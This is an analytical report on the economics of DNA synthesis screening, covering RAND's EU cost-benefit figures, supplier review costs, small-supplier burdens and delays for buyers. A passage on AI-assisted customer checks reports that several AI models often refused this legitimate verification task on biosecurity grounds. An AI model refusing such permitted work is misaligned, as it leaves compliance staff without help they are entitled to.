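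A bigger part of the loss comes from orders that customers would no longer place. Some researchers would avoid work that might fall under the rules, others could afford fewer projects, and some programs would leave the EU. RAND estimates that these reactions would reduce orders by 0.6 percent under a mandate, by 0.1 percent under a condition, and not at all under guidance. It values each lost order at an average of €1,000, several times the price of a typical gene, with a range from €100 to €3,100.

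The high value reflects what RAND expects researchers to do without the DNA. They might make it themselves, find a supplier that ignores the rules, move abroad, or give up the project. If they make it themselves, their laboratory has to provide the time and equipment. If they move, the EU loses tax revenue, well-paid jobs and the benefits of having related firms close together. If they give up, the research is lost. RAND assumes that biological research is worth 50 to 300 times what it costs, and credits the EU with a share of that value equal to its share of the world economy.

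Much of the €310 million falls on taxpayers, workers and future patients rather than on laboratories, and few of these people would connect it with DNA screening. The table omits some losses, such as those to people in India and Brazil when a vaccine project in Germany is abandoned. Relocation, by contrast, counts as a loss to the EU even though the science still gets done and the country that receives the laboratory gains.

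The estimate of 0.6 percent rests on little direct evidence. Apart from scoping talks with the European Commission, RAND interviewed five people: three at suppliers, one screening expert and one university user. RAND acknowledges that these five do not represent the sector, and one customer is too few to show how thousands of laboratories would respond to a new law.

### If suppliers pass everything on

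The table lists €270 million under suppliers because they would do the screening, though RAND states that they may absorb some of the cost and pass on the rest. RAND does not assume a particular split in its model, but does calculate the effect if customers pay for everything. Suppliers' and researchers' costs together equal about 20 percent of the value of the synthetic nucleic acids market, so obtaining DNA would cost about 20 percent more. Because DNA usually makes up less than 1 percent of a research budget, research costs would rise by at most 0.2 percent.

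The 20 percent increase includes the laboratory's own paperwork. In an average year, suppliers' screening costs about four times as much as researchers' compliance, so roughly 16 percentage points of the increase would appear on the invoice and the other 4 would be staff time.

The result also depends heavily on the kind of laboratory. A laboratory with a budget of €500,000 that spends 1 percent of it on DNA pays €5,000 now and would pay €1,000 more, including staff time. A laboratory of the same size whose main work is designing and testing genes might spend 10 percent on DNA. Its extra cost would be €10,000, or 2 percent of its budget, which might mean one fewer summer student or a cheaper instrument. The limit of 0.2 percent therefore holds for typical laboratories but understates the burden on those that use the most DNA.

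RAND does not specify how buyers and suppliers would split the cost, but its other estimates imply that buyers would bear nearly all of it. If a 20 percent rise in the price of DNA reduces orders by only 0.6 percent, D is 0.6 / 20, or 0.03. With an S of 1.8, the buyers' share is 1.8 / 1.83, or 98 percent. Even an S of 1 gives 97 percent. The formula is meant for small cost increases, and 20 percent is not very small, but buyers who hardly reduce their orders can do little to make suppliers absorb any of the cost.

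Some buyers would cut their orders much more. If a laboratory cannot raise its DNA budget and the invoice price goes up by 16 percent, it can buy only 1 / 1.16, or 86 percent, of what it bought before, a loss of about one order in seven. Suppliers would then have to absorb a larger share of the cost because customers would be ordering less, but more research would be lost too. RAND's low figure for lost orders depends in effect on laboratories finding the money elsewhere. That is plausible for most of them, since the sum is small compared with salaries and equipment, but less so for a student project or a startup near the end of its funding.

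Costs would probably also fall unevenly across suppliers. Larger ones can spread the cost of a compliance department over many orders, and RAND expects smaller firms and research groups to face heavier relative burdens unless governments design the rules with them in mind. RAND did not have the time or budget to model small and large firms separately. If some small suppliers left the market, the remaining ones could raise prices more easily, and the estimates above do not account for that.

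### How far to trust the totals

On its web page for the study, RAND puts the net benefit of a mandate at €4.6 billion annually, but that figure is for 2036, the last year in the model, when the market is largest. The ten-year average is €3.5 billion. The net benefit of a funding condition is €1.1 billion in 2036 and €780 million on average, and that of guidance is €193 million and €140 million. A mandate's ratio of benefits to costs hardly changes, at 5.6 in 2036 and 6.2 on average, so the widely quoted return of about €6 per €1 still holds. However, comparing the €4.6 billion with the average annual cost of €660 million mixes a single-year figure with a ten-year average.

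Choosing a mandate over a condition adds about €520 million a year in costs and €3.2 billion in benefits, again about €6 in benefits for each €1 in costs. Most of the extra benefit comes from the mandate's much wider coverage, which in RAND's model stops a far larger share of attacks.

In about 7 percent of the simulated scenarios, a mandate's expected costs exceeded its expected benefits, usually because the simulation had drawn a low probability of a pandemic. The chance that a mandate would turn out to have been unnecessary is higher, because its expected benefit is mostly a small reduction in the chance of an enormous disaster. Over any particular ten years, a mandate would most likely prevent no pandemic, while suppliers and laboratories would pay for it every year.

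RAND also calculated how far single assumptions could change before a mandate stopped being worthwhile in 2036:

- The model puts the chance of a human-caused pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 at 1 to 1.5 percent in 2027. The mandate fails if the chance is below 0.06 percent.
- Such a pandemic would do €12 trillion to €28 trillion of harm to the EU. The mandate fails if the expected harm is below €1 trillion.
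- At least 20 percent of orders must comply with the rule.
- The mandate fails if more than 11 percent of current research stops or leaves the EU, compared with the 0.6 percent that RAND expects.

RAND's own tables seem to support smaller margins than these. Benefits in 2036 are 5.6 times costs and vary almost in proportion to the assumed chance of a pandemic, so they should fall to the level of costs when that chance is about a sixth of the assumed value, or roughly 0.2 percent a year. A similar check on research loss, which is €470 million in 2036, suggests that the net benefit would vanish if 6 or 7 percent of research were lost. On RAND's central assumptions, a mandate's benefits still comfortably exceed its costs, but the margin is perhaps a third to a half of what the published thresholds imply.

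The threshold for lost research matters most for how the costs are divided. If every laboratory in the EU had a fixed DNA budget and cut one order in seven, the 14 percent loss would exceed even RAND's threshold of 11 percent. This comparison overstates the loss, because laboratories would drop their least valuable orders first, while RAND values every lost order at €1,000. Still, it shows that the case for a mandate depends on laboratories being able to absorb the higher price. Public funders could help them do so by increasing grants, which would shift the cost to taxpayers.

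RAND's page also states that Sentinel Bio, the funder behind the DNA supply chain guide, commissioned the study, but it describes the work as independently initiated and says that donors have no influence on the findings. Sentinel Bio's *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026) sets a goal of having more than 80 percent of suppliers screen both orders and customers by 2030, at low cost to legitimate buyers, so the funder would welcome a finding of high benefits and low costs. The cost estimates seem less open to suspicion because RAND chose high values for some of them, including the cost of reviewing a flagged order. The benefit estimates depend much more on judgment. For instance, the pandemic probability comes from a survey of experts by the Forecasting Research Institute.

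An earlier British study reached a similar conclusion but estimated a lower return. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, published it in December 2025. Hovde and colleagues report that it found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent on screening, and they expect broadly similar results for the United States. RAND adapted the British model, and Richard Bruns co-wrote both studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be. An error in the shared structure, such as how the model represents attackers, would affect both.

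Market size may explain some of the difference in returns. RAND counts only harm to the EU. A larger economy places more of the world's DNA orders, so more of the risk starts there, and it has more people and output to lose in a pandemic. The benefits of screening grow for both reasons, while the costs grow mainly with the number of orders. This method will therefore give a lower return for a country of Britain's size even if screening works equally well there. British suppliers and laboratories would pay for a British mandate, but most of the people it protected from a pandemic would live in other countries.

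## What DNA suppliers pay to screen orders and customers

DNA suppliers that screen orders and customers spend most of their screening money on staff. Software can compare an ordered sequence with a database of dangerous ones for pennies, but a person has to decide whether the customer should have the gene, which can take hours. In 2015 the J. Craig Venter Institute, a US genomics research center, estimated that following up flagged orders with customers took 87 percent of screening time. Acelas cited this estimate in *AI to screen DNA orders* when seeking funding for software to speed up the work. The estimate is old, but the suppliers that RAND interviewed also attributed their costs to labor, training and customer checks rather than to the screening tool. If the 2015 proportions still hold, instant sequence screening would save a supplier at most 13 percent of its screening time.

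### The cost of each step

According to *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis*, suppliers verify a customer's identity when the customer opens an account, and check the shipping and payment details when an order arrives. In the identity check that Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian (2026) describe in *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*, the supplier compares the name with government watchlists, makes sure that the email domain matches the stated institution, and looks up the address on a map. Many suppliers already collect these details for delivery. Two minutes of checking would cost a one-time $1.80 for each new customer at $54 an hour, the wage that Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026) use in *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*.

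The order then goes through sequence screening, which costs an average of £0.10 per gene-length order in the British cost–benefit model that RAND adapted. Suppliers can use free tools, including SecureDNA, SeqScreen Nano and the Common Mechanism, which comes from IBBIS, a biosecurity nonprofit in Geneva. They can also buy commercial software from Battelle, Aclid or RTX BBN. Some vendors take over both sequence and customer screening, a service Hovde and colleagues call "compliance in a box".

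*Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* points out that a supplier must either employ people who understand molecular biology, bioinformatics and computing to run a free screening tool or keep paying for commercial software. Many suppliers also promise customers not to share their sequences with third parties, because an unpublished gene design can be a valuable trade secret. This promise makes it harder to outsource screening.

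When the software finds a match, someone may have to judge whether it matters, since a gene from a dangerous bacterium may only help the cell digest sugar. Several tools now sort matches by level of concern, with Battelle's using five levels. Carter and colleagues note that the levels differ between tools and still take specialized knowledge to interpret. The British model allows only £0.53 for sequence screening of a flagged order, which would pay for less than a minute of a reviewer's time. Suppliers may consider this too low. *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security* reports that many comments on US screening guidance named manual review of false alarms as the greatest cost of screening because it requires expert staff.

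The customer follow-up costs £73 per flagged order in the British model, well over 100 times as much as the sequence check. Under the IBBIS guidance that Carter and colleagues describe, the follow-up can involve a video call or a government identity document, evidence such as publications or grants, and a signature from the institution's biosafety officer. If the institution has no biosafety officer, the supplier looks for other signs that the institution is genuine, such as legal registration or safety training.

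Much of this work is slow because information about customers and their orders is often vague or hard to interpret. Customers asked how they will use a sequence often write only "research purposes". Watchlists produce false matches between people with similar names, especially when the names come from non-Latin scripts. Even a detailed answer can be hard to assess. At an IBBIS workshop, a participant with a doctorate in biomedical engineering struggled to judge orders involving a citrus bacterium, a malaria parasite and a dangerous strain of *E. coli*, since an expert on one may know little about the others.

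Storing the records is cheap. A gene of 3,000 letters takes up about three kilobytes, so 100,000 such genes would take up about 300 megabytes. Keeping customer details current takes more effort. Under UK guidance, suppliers should ask customers for updated information every 18 months, according to Epstein and colleagues. A supplier with 9,000 customers would send 6,000 such requests a year. Handling the replies at one minute each would take 100 hours of staff time, worth $5,400.

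Reporting a flagged order costs suppliers little now, partly because they often have nowhere to report it. The suppliers RAND interviewed had contacts in the UK and the United States but knew of none for the EU, and they did not know what authorities did with reports. If each report required under the US policy of November 2026 takes ten minutes, it will add $9 to the cost of a flagged order.

Suppliers also have to check that their screening works. HHS's *SynNA Companion Guide* recommends testing it periodically and considering penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into the system. The price of a penetration test depends little on how many orders the supplier handles, so it is a larger burden for small companies.

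### What AI saves on a customer check

Acelas and colleagues tested whether AI could do the research for a customer follow-up more cheaply. They compiled 41 profiles of real researchers and paired each with a simulated order for a sequence of concern. The task was to confirm where the customer worked, whether the institution did life sciences research, and whether it owned the customer's email domain, then to search sanctions lists and look for earlier work related to the order. Five AI models did this with web search alone, then with added access to sanctions and publication databases. Two of the study's coauthors, who had both worked on customer screening tools, split the profiles and did the same task by hand.

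A manual check took 15.6 minutes on average and cost $14.04. The best AI setup, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the databases, reduced this to 2.5 minutes and $1.18. The AI accounted for 10 cents of that, and the other $1.08, more than 90 percent of the cost, paid for a person to read its report and decide what to do with the order.

Gemini passed 89.8 percent of the tests and the human screeners 79.7 percent, but most of the tests concerned the quality and relevance of the evidence. The decision that matters most to a supplier is whether to raise a concern about the customer, and Gemini got that right 90.2 percent of the time and the humans 89.0 percent. With only 41 profiles, that difference is too small to show which was more accurate. The result is stronger evidence that AI lowers the cost of the check than that it improves accuracy. The human screeners were two coauthors with no training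 for this particular task, so professionals might have done better.

When checking email addresses, the AI models missed 15 percent of the warnings they should have raised about Chinese customers, compared with under 5 percent for customers elsewhere. This usually happened because they accepted a personal address from an otherwise reputable researcher. Only 12 profiles were Chinese, so the exact rate is uncertain. Customers initially face fewer questions when a warning is missed, but a supplier that corrected the error would have to contact more Chinese researchers, most of them legitimate, which would take time for both sides.

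The savings may be smaller with ordinary customers, because every person in the study had publications, patents or other public traces, while real buyers include students, technicians and employees of startups that avoid publicity. A separate trial tested deception with an invented customer who claimed to work for a company whose web address closely resembled a real Belgian firm's. Eight of the ten AI setups used facts about the real firm to clear the fake one, though all ten noticed most of the other warning signs. The human reviewer would have had to catch the mistake, and in the main study the reviewer spent little more than a minute on each report.

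Safeguards on AI models were also an obstacle. Acelas and colleagues excluded several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, because they often refused the task on biosecurity grounds. A supplier's compliance staff can lose time to safeguards meant to stop the same people they are trying to detect. A materials-first policy would remove this obstacle, but so would giving suppliers vetted access to the models.

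### Why the estimates range from $14 to €100

RAND assumed that a customer check costs €100 per flagged order. It called this figure conservative and acknowledged that some companies cite about $20. Acelas and colleagues put a manual check even lower, at $14.04, but Acelas reports elsewhere that companies can spend several hours on one flagged order. Three hours at $54 an hour would cost $162.

These figures cover different amounts of work. Acelas and colleagues counted the time from opening a customer's profile to making a first decision. If the decision was to ask the customer for more information, they left out the emails, the documents and the second review. They also left out training and software setup. They took the wage from advertised salaries for customer service jobs at a large DNA supplier, and a senior scientist would cost more. RAND's model includes time from senior staff, but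 its figure is not independent of the British £73.

The missing correspondence could raise the average cost of screening a flagged order well above the $14.04 for the check alone. If two more hours of contact with the customer cost $108, and one flagged order in 18 needs them, the average is about $20, the figure that some companies cite. If one in four needs them, the average is about $41. At $1.15 to the euro, the average would reach RAND's €100 only if more than nine in ten needed the extra contact. The €100 therefore seems high for a supplier whose customers are mostly established universities, but plausible for one that sells to many new companies.

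AI would lower the cost of the first check but not of further contact with customers, which limits the total saving. In the middle case, the first check would fall from $14.04 to $1.18, a saving of 92 percent, while further contact would still cost an average of $27. The total would fall from $41 to $28, a saving of 31 percent. Acelas and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested AI on requesting information from customers, a task they think should stay with humans.

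Suppliers can reduce the correspondence by asking for documents in advance. IBBIS publishes free forms for this, and US guidance recommends that customers declare sequences of concern and supply proof of legitimacy with the order. Much of the work then moves to the customer's laboratory. A researcher who spends half an hour on a form saves the supplier money, but the total cost falls only if the researcher can find the answers faster than the supplier could. That is likely for a grant number or a biosafety approval. A reusable approval would save both sides more. Hovde and colleagues suggest that the government share its list of institutions registered to hold select agents, so that screening companies could clear researchers at those institutions without repeating the same questions.

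### How many orders need a follow-up

How often a supplier has to follow up on an order matters more than what each follow-up costs. RAND expects suppliers to flag between 0.5 and 4 percent of orders under new rules, and to release 95 to 99 percent of the flagged orders after review. These are forecasts, and suppliers could change either rate by adjusting their software or their tolerance for risk. The British figures imply that about 1.3 percent of gene-length orders are flagged, which is within RAND's range. At that rate, a cost of £73 per flagged order averages out to £0.95 across all gene-length orders, the model's figure.

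For a supplier with 100,000 orders a year, a flag rate of 0.5 to 4 percent means 500 to 4,000 follow-ups. These would cost €50,000 to €400,000 at €100 each, or $10,000 to $80,000 at $20 each. The flag rate varies eightfold and the cost per check nearly sixfold, so a supplier at the top of both ranges would pay almost 50 times as much as one at the bottom. RAND's analysis lists the chance of a serious flag and the minutes spent on the customer check that follows among the five inputs that most affect the total cost of a mandate.

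Suppliers spend nearly all of this money checking customers whose orders they then fill. If they release 95 percent of flagged orders, they do 20 checks for every order they refuse, which costs €2,000. If they release 99 percent, they do 100 checks, which costs €10,000. Most refused customers are probably legitimate too, so finding one real attacker would cost far more. The checks can still be worth the money, partly because they discourage some attackers from ordering.

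Spread over all 100,000 orders, the follow-ups cost between €0.50 and €4 per order. That is a small addition to the price of a gene that sells for $70 to $210. Gemler, Flyangolts and colleagues (2026) note in *A perspective and demonstration of an approach to screening synthetic nucleic acid* that it would be a large addition for a short piece of DNA, which is much cheaper to make. If such a piece sold for $10, €4 would be nearly half its price. Some suppliers told RAND that screening shorter sequences would also flag a larger share of orders, especially those for diagnostic tests, because a short stretch of DNA is more likely to match something dangerous by coincidence. Gemler and colleagues propose checking whether the fragments in an order could be assembled into a dangerous gene, either with each other or with fragments from the customer's other orders. A supplier could then ignore many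 isolated matches.

As DNA prices fall, screening costs take up a larger share of each sale. *Safety by design* reported in 2023 that the cost of making DNA had fallen while the cost of screening had not. An average screening cost of $4 is 0.4 percent of the price of a $1,000 gene but 4 percent of the price of a $100 gene. AI-assisted review could slow or reverse this trend, but only for the follow-up work that AI can do.

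### Why small suppliers pay more per order

Suppose a supplier employs one full-time reviewer at $54 an hour for 2,000 hours a year, for a total of $108,000. The table compares a supplier that handles 5,000 orders with one that handles 500,000, using RAND's flag rates and the 15.6-minute manual check.

| | 5,000 orders a year | 500,000 orders a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one reviewer per order | $21.60 | $0.22 |
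| Flagged orders | 25 to 200 | 2,500 to 20,000 |
| Hours of review needed | 6.5 to 52 | 650 to 5,200 |

The small supplier pays $21.60 per order, 100 times as much as the large supplier, and that would probably eliminate its profit on a $100 gene. Its reviewer would have at most 52 hours of work a year. At the highest flag rate, the large supplier would need three reviewers, which would raise its cost to $0.65 per order.

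A small company would avoid hiring a full-time reviewer if it could. It might give the job to a scientist who also does other work, or pay an outside screener for each check. If it paid for only 52 hours, screening would cost about $0.56 per order, close to the large supplier's cost. If both suppliers had full-time staff, longer follow-ups would narrow the gap in cost per order, because the large supplier would have to hire more people. At two hours per flagged order and the highest flag rate, the large supplier would need 20 reviewers and pay $4.32 per order, while the small one could still manage with one reviewer.

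Small suppliers' lasting disadvantage comes from fixed costs. A supplier has to learn the rules, write procedures, train staff, arrange tests and deal with inspectors, whether it ships 5,000 orders or 500,000. If this work costs $50,000 a year, it adds $10 to each of the small supplier's orders and 10 cents to each of the large one's. Outsourcing the reviews would not remove this cost, because the supplier would still be responsible for complying. The legal and management costs that RAND expects a mandate to add are largely fixed.

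Small suppliers do have the advantage of often knowing their customers. Carter and colleagues give the examples of university core facilities, which serve researchers at their own institution, and specialist contract research companies. Both learn who a customer is and what the DNA is for while negotiating the work. Large resellers, by contrast, handle many orders and have little contact with customers. The company that makes the DNA for a reseller may not know who will use it and has to rely on the reseller to check.

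### Would a mandate entrench the largest suppliers?

Hovde and two colleagues report that some policymakers fear a screening mandate would protect established suppliers by raising the cost of entering the market. Economists call the broader problem, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves, regulatory capture. The three researchers find the fear largely unpersuasive. Two of them work for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports mandatory screening, and Anemone Franz was a visiting fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank known for favoring free markets.

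Their main argument is about market structure. About four companies (IDT, Twist, GenScript and Thermo Fisher) control a significant part of the bulk market, and all can afford to screen, so they would keep competing fiercely. Dozens of smaller companies sell unusually long, complex or accurate DNA, and screening is a small part of their high technical costs. The main obstacle for newcomers to the bulk market is matching the efficiency of large-scale manufacturing, rather than screening.

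A specialist that sells a hard-to-make piece of DNA for $2,000 can absorb $20 of screening, but a newcomer that wants to sell ordinary genes at low prices may find that harder. Competition among four large companies doesn't help a fifth enter the market, and if manufacturing already favors large companies, a fixed compliance cost adds to the newcomer's disadvantage. Suppliers that RAND interviewed mostly supported a screening mandate but recognized that companies with few orders or thin margins might need help complying.

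Hovde and colleagues also argue that free tools keep the cost of screening low, but these tools reduce the cost of only the cheapest step. A newcomer who downloads the software still has to pay for reviewers, procedures and tests. The paper acknowledges that human review can be more costly because it generally requires highly skilled labor.

Hovde and colleagues were premature in claiming, in January 2026, that many suppliers would face little extra burden. They reasoned that recipients of federal research money already had to buy from suppliers that screen, but the 2024 requirement was then under review and had no replacement. Their argument will be stronger after October 2027, when suppliers to federally funded laboratories will have paid for certification anyway.

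Suppliers have described being uncertain about what the rules require. A small company has to pay for legal advice on an unclear rule just as a large one does, but it has fewer orders to spread the bill over. A clear standard could therefore save small suppliers more per order than large ones. It could also help them indirectly by encouraging more companies to sell screening services and compete on price.

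Screening costs also depend on how the government enforces the standard. Hovde and colleagues want light paperwork for startups that already work closely with their customers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) called for third-party assessments to stress-test suppliers' screening, because letting suppliers vouch for themselves had left dangerous gaps. Both proposals are reasonable, but they conflict. If an assessment cost $20,000 a year, it would add $4 to each order at the small supplier and 4 cents at the large one. Charging small companies less would solve most of this problem, though someone else, probably the taxpayer, would have to cover the difference.

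A mandate probably wouldn't do much to protect the four large suppliers from competition with each other or with specialists. It could discourage small sellers of ordinary DNA, and how much depends mainly on the fixed cost of proving compliance. No study has measured that cost for suppliers of different sizes.

### How suppliers that skip screening undercut the rest

Two hypothetical suppliers each sell 100,000 genes a year at $100 apiece and earn $1 million before screening costs. One screens, at RAND's figure of €100 per flagged order. At $1.15 to the euro, it pays between $57,500 and $460,000 a year, or 6 to 46 percent of its profit. The other, which doesn't screen, can keep that money or cut its price by up to $4.60 per gene and still earn as much as its rival.

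A supplier that doesn't screen can deliver faster. According to EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025), short pieces of DNA can arrive within 24 hours in many places and genes in about a week, so customers notice even a brief hold. Customers whose orders trigger checks are the most likely to switch to a supplier that doesn't screen. Both attackers and vaccine laboratories that regularly order genes from dangerous viruses have more to gain from switching than a laboratory that studies yeast.

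Established suppliers disagree about how much business they lose by screening. Most of the three that RAND interviewed favored a screening mandate, saying they could not compete with companies that skip screening or ignore its results. Others saw no harm to their business. In *Screening State of Play*, an interview study of members of the suppliers' consortium, three companies with their own screening databases did not find the procedures too costly. The other established members interviewed noticed the expense, but many of them considered it reasonable compared with the cost of producing a dangerous sequence. Seven companies charged customers for at least part of the cost of screening or of import and export procedures, which suggests that competition from unscreened DNA does not always prevent suppliers from passing on these costs.

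*Safety by design* suggests removing the disadvantage without a mandate by reducing false alarms, sending follow-ups to specialized companies, or paying suppliers to screen. Paying suppliers would move the cost to taxpayers, who also receive most of the protection. The payments would need careful design, because a fixed amount per order would reward suppliers that run the software and ignore the results.

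A mandate could have the same weakness. A supplier that runs a free tool on every order but barely questions its customers avoids most of the cost of screening while appearing to comply. Inspectors can test screening software by sending it sequences known to be dangerous, but customer checks are harder to judge. Before the US policy of November 2026, Carter and colleagues concluded that standards for customer screening were not yet settled enough to certify suppliers against them.

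They propose starting with a short list of cases in which every responsible supplier would ask more questions, such as a customer who tries to stay anonymous, wants delivery to a home address, or shares a name with someone on the UN sanctions list. Inspectors could place mock orders with these features and see which suppliers followed up. A supplier could still save money by handling subtler cases carelessly, but it could no longer skip the human part of screening altogether.

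## Delay and paperwork for university and small-company laboratories

When a supplier asks about a flagged order, the customer may need longer to prepare an answer than the supplier needs to review it. The supplier first contacts whoever placed the order. According to *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry*, one person often orders DNA for a whole laboratory, so a lab manager or student may have to pass the questions on to the researcher who needs it. That researcher explains the experiment and gathers evidence, such as a publication record, proof of institutional approval or a regulatory permit. *Screening State of Play* found that some suppliers also want an export license or proof of suitable biosafety procedures. If the supplier wants an institutional sign-off, a biosafety officer has to check what work the laboratory is approved to do.

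Some ordinary purchases look suspicious under these rules. US guidance treats a mismatch between the proposed use and the buyer's job as a warning sign, which a lab manager could trigger by ordering a virus gene for a colleague. Another warning sign is an unusual request for confidentiality, which a company could make to protect an unpatented design.

If the researcher spends an hour on the reply and the biosafety officer half an hour, both at $60 an hour, answering the flag costs the buyer $90. That is about the price of a cheap gene, and more than six times the $14.04 that a supplier's first manual check cost in the study described earlier. Genes normally take about a week to arrive, so a one-week hold also doubles the wait, which matters most when the laboratory has already prepared cells or booked an instrument.

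A buyer who runs out of patience can order elsewhere. Each supplier sets its own criteria for filling an order, so another may ask for different documents or none. But the buyer has to open a new account and, at a university, may need the purchasing office to approve the new supplier.

### Twelve orders for the same material

NIST experienced this inconsistency as a customer. It regularly buys fragments of viral genomes to make reference materials for diagnostic tests. In June 2025, according to NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, it ordered three plasmids (small rings of DNA) containing the short stretches that laboratory tests use to detect mpox, smallpox and related viruses. The supplier flagged the smallpox sequence and followed up with NIST before filling the order. NIST then placed the same order with other suppliers, asking for plasmids, linear fragments or both.

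Three of twelve orders went through without follow-up. NIST gives three possible reasons: the supplier did not screen for sequences of concern, it screened and judged the sequences safe, or it found a sequence of concern but recognized NIST as a legitimate customer. The suppliers of the other nine followed up to varying degrees. Some orders also ran into technical problems unrelated to biosecurity.

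Buying the same material therefore took extra work with some suppliers and none with others, and a buyer could not easily have predicted which. Two of the three possible reasons are consistent with careful screening, so the exercise does not show that a quarter of suppliers fail to screen. Twelve orders are also too few to estimate an industry-wide rate, especially since some suppliers may have received more than one.

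NIST is also an unusual customer. A supplier can confirm in minutes that it is a federal agency with a government email address, that it helps write the standards suppliers follow, and that it has an obvious reason to buy viral fragments. An unknown company ordering the same plasmids would probably face at least as many follow-ups and need longer to satisfy them. A laboratory that studies yeast would face far fewer than nine in twelve because it has no reason to order smallpox sequences. The exercise therefore probably understates the burden on little-known buyers of viral DNA and greatly overstates it for most others. NIST's account does not give the length of the delays, which would be the most useful figure for estimating their cost.

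### Who does the work inside a university

Texas A&M University's *Guidance on Purchasing of Synthetic Nucleic Acids or Synthesis Equipment* (2025) required researchers to confirm before buying that the supplier had declared its compliance with the 2024 federal framework and that the university's biosafety committee had approved their use of the material. If the work involved a sequence of concern, the research security and export controls office also had to review it first. Some transfers needed a contract from another office as well, so a researcher might deal with three offices before the supplier asked any questions.

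Texas A&M applied these steps to all life sciences research, whoever funded it. Other universities may do the same because they now risk losing all their federal funding. Private funders of university research would then bear part of the cost of a federal rule.

Universities can share some of the work. A 2022 California law, AB 1963, required the California State University to write guidance on buying synthetic genes and asked the University of California to do the same. Staff from purchasing, safety, grants administration and research offices took part, according to California State University's *Guidance on Purchasing Gene Synthesis Equipment or Products*. The University of California's *Guidance on Purchasing Gene Synthesis Equipment or Products* links to a shared list of suppliers and their status, so laboratories do not have to investigate suppliers themselves. The federal list of certified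 suppliers should spare laboratories nationwide the same work.

Biosafety officers have less time to spare than these procedures assume. Gillum and Moritz, two biosafety specialists, write in *Why implementation gaps could undermine synthetic nucleic acid oversight* that university biosafety offices commonly have fewer than three full-time professionals. The same people support committees on biosafety and animal research, review experiments that could be misused, train staff and respond to accidents. A new federal duty does not by itself pay for new staff, so the university must find the money or delay other work. Gillum and Moritz want federal grants for staff and shared screening tools. They wrote from professional experience and did not measure hours or costs, and their profession would benefit from the funding, but an office that small plainly cannot absorb much more work.

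Purchasing is also hard to control. Gillum and Moritz point out that many researchers buy with institutional credit cards, which usually bypass advance approval, and that tight budgets push them toward the cheapest seller. To prevent violations, a university may have to block card purchases from uncertified suppliers or route every DNA order through a central office. Central review would delay thousands of harmless orders to catch a few violations.

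Scientists gave the November 2026 policy qualified support. Drew Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to 王's account of the reporting in Science. Kevin Esvelt, who predicted the extra work for biosafety officers, also welcomed the policy. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins considered screening necessary but wanted more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

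Most of the extra work Esvelt expects will probably come from setting up controls rather than from reviewing flagged orders. If a university places 10,000 DNA orders a year, 1 percent are flagged, and a biosafety officer spends half an hour on each flagged order, the reviews would take 50 hours a year. An inventory of old material would take far longer. Gillum and Moritz, who feared in 2025 that new rules would require one, estimate that a typical laboratory has tens of thousands of DNA constructs in its freezers, many with little documentation. Checking 20,000 of them at one minute each would take 333 hours, and a university may have a hundred such laboratories. The duties that NTI and CITI Program describe in the 2026 policy concern new purchases, so universities seem to have avoided the inventory, which was the largest potential burden.

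A draft biosafety policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend oversight from research with recombinant or synthetic DNA to all biohazards, while reducing administrative requirements for low-risk work. This could save biosafety offices time or take up more of it, depending on how much low-risk work they could stop reviewing. University core facilities that make DNA for other researchers face a bigger change. The 2024 framework counted them as suppliers if they sold synthesis as a service, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. If the new policy treats them the same way, they will have to meet the requirements for certified suppliers, perhaps by paying an outside screener.

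### Four buyers under the same rule

A large university can easily answer most questions from suppliers because its name is familiar, its email domain is easy to verify, and it has a biosafety officer to sign forms. Its main burden is internal procedures, and it can spread that work over thousands of orders.

A start-up with no publications has less evidence that it is legitimate. Its founders may not want to publish before filing a patent, and its website may be only a few weeks old. AI-assisted checks may not help, because Acelas and colleagues tested them only on people with a public record. Delay is also more expensive for a start-up than for a university. A company with enough money for one year loses nearly 4 percent of its remaining time if a two-week hold stops its main project. Staff can often do other work while they wait, but a company with only one product has less of it.

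Community laboratories, where members of the public can do biology outside a university or company, may have trouble opening an account with a supplier. Some have no biosafety officer, and members who want home delivery would trigger one of the warning signs that Carter and colleagues propose for customer screening. Suppliers also have a commercial reason to refuse them, since several hours of follow-up can cost more than the price of a $100 gene. A supplier may accept that loss to win a customer who will order hundreds of genes, but is unlikely to do so for one who will order five. Even a community laboratory without federal funding may face these checks if its supplier applies them to everyone.

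A virology group at a well-known university can prove its legitimacy but may have to do so repeatedly. Gillum and Moritz give the example of the Ebola virus glycoprotein, which the virus uses to attach to cells. Researchers study it with plasmids that cannot replicate or cause infection, to avoid handling the virus itself. Screening software may still flag the gene because it comes from Ebola. The group's burden depends heavily on how broadly NIST defines a sequence of concern. Under the 2024 framework, the definition was due to expand in October 2026 from regulated pathogens and toxins to any sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity.

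The table shows how the burden might differ. The numbers are assumptions, though the overall share of flagged orders, 1.5 percent, is within the range RAND expects. Staff hours include the researcher's and the biosafety officer's time but not the wait.

| Buyer | Orders a year | Flagged orders | Staff hours per flagged order | Staff hours a year | Minutes per order placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
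| Large university | 10,000 | 100 | 1.5 | 150 | 0.9 |
| Start-up | 100 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4.8 |
| Community laboratory | 20 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Virology group | 100 | 50 | 1.5 | 75 | 45 |

The virology group spends 45 minutes of staff time per order, 50 times as much as the university, and loses almost two working weeks a year. The average across all 10,220 orders is only 1.4 minutes because 98 percent of them come from the university. A survey that gave every order equal weight would therefore miss the virology group's burden. Counting only staff time would also miss the risk to the start-up and the community laboratory, which spend few hours on paperwork but could lose a project to a single refusal.

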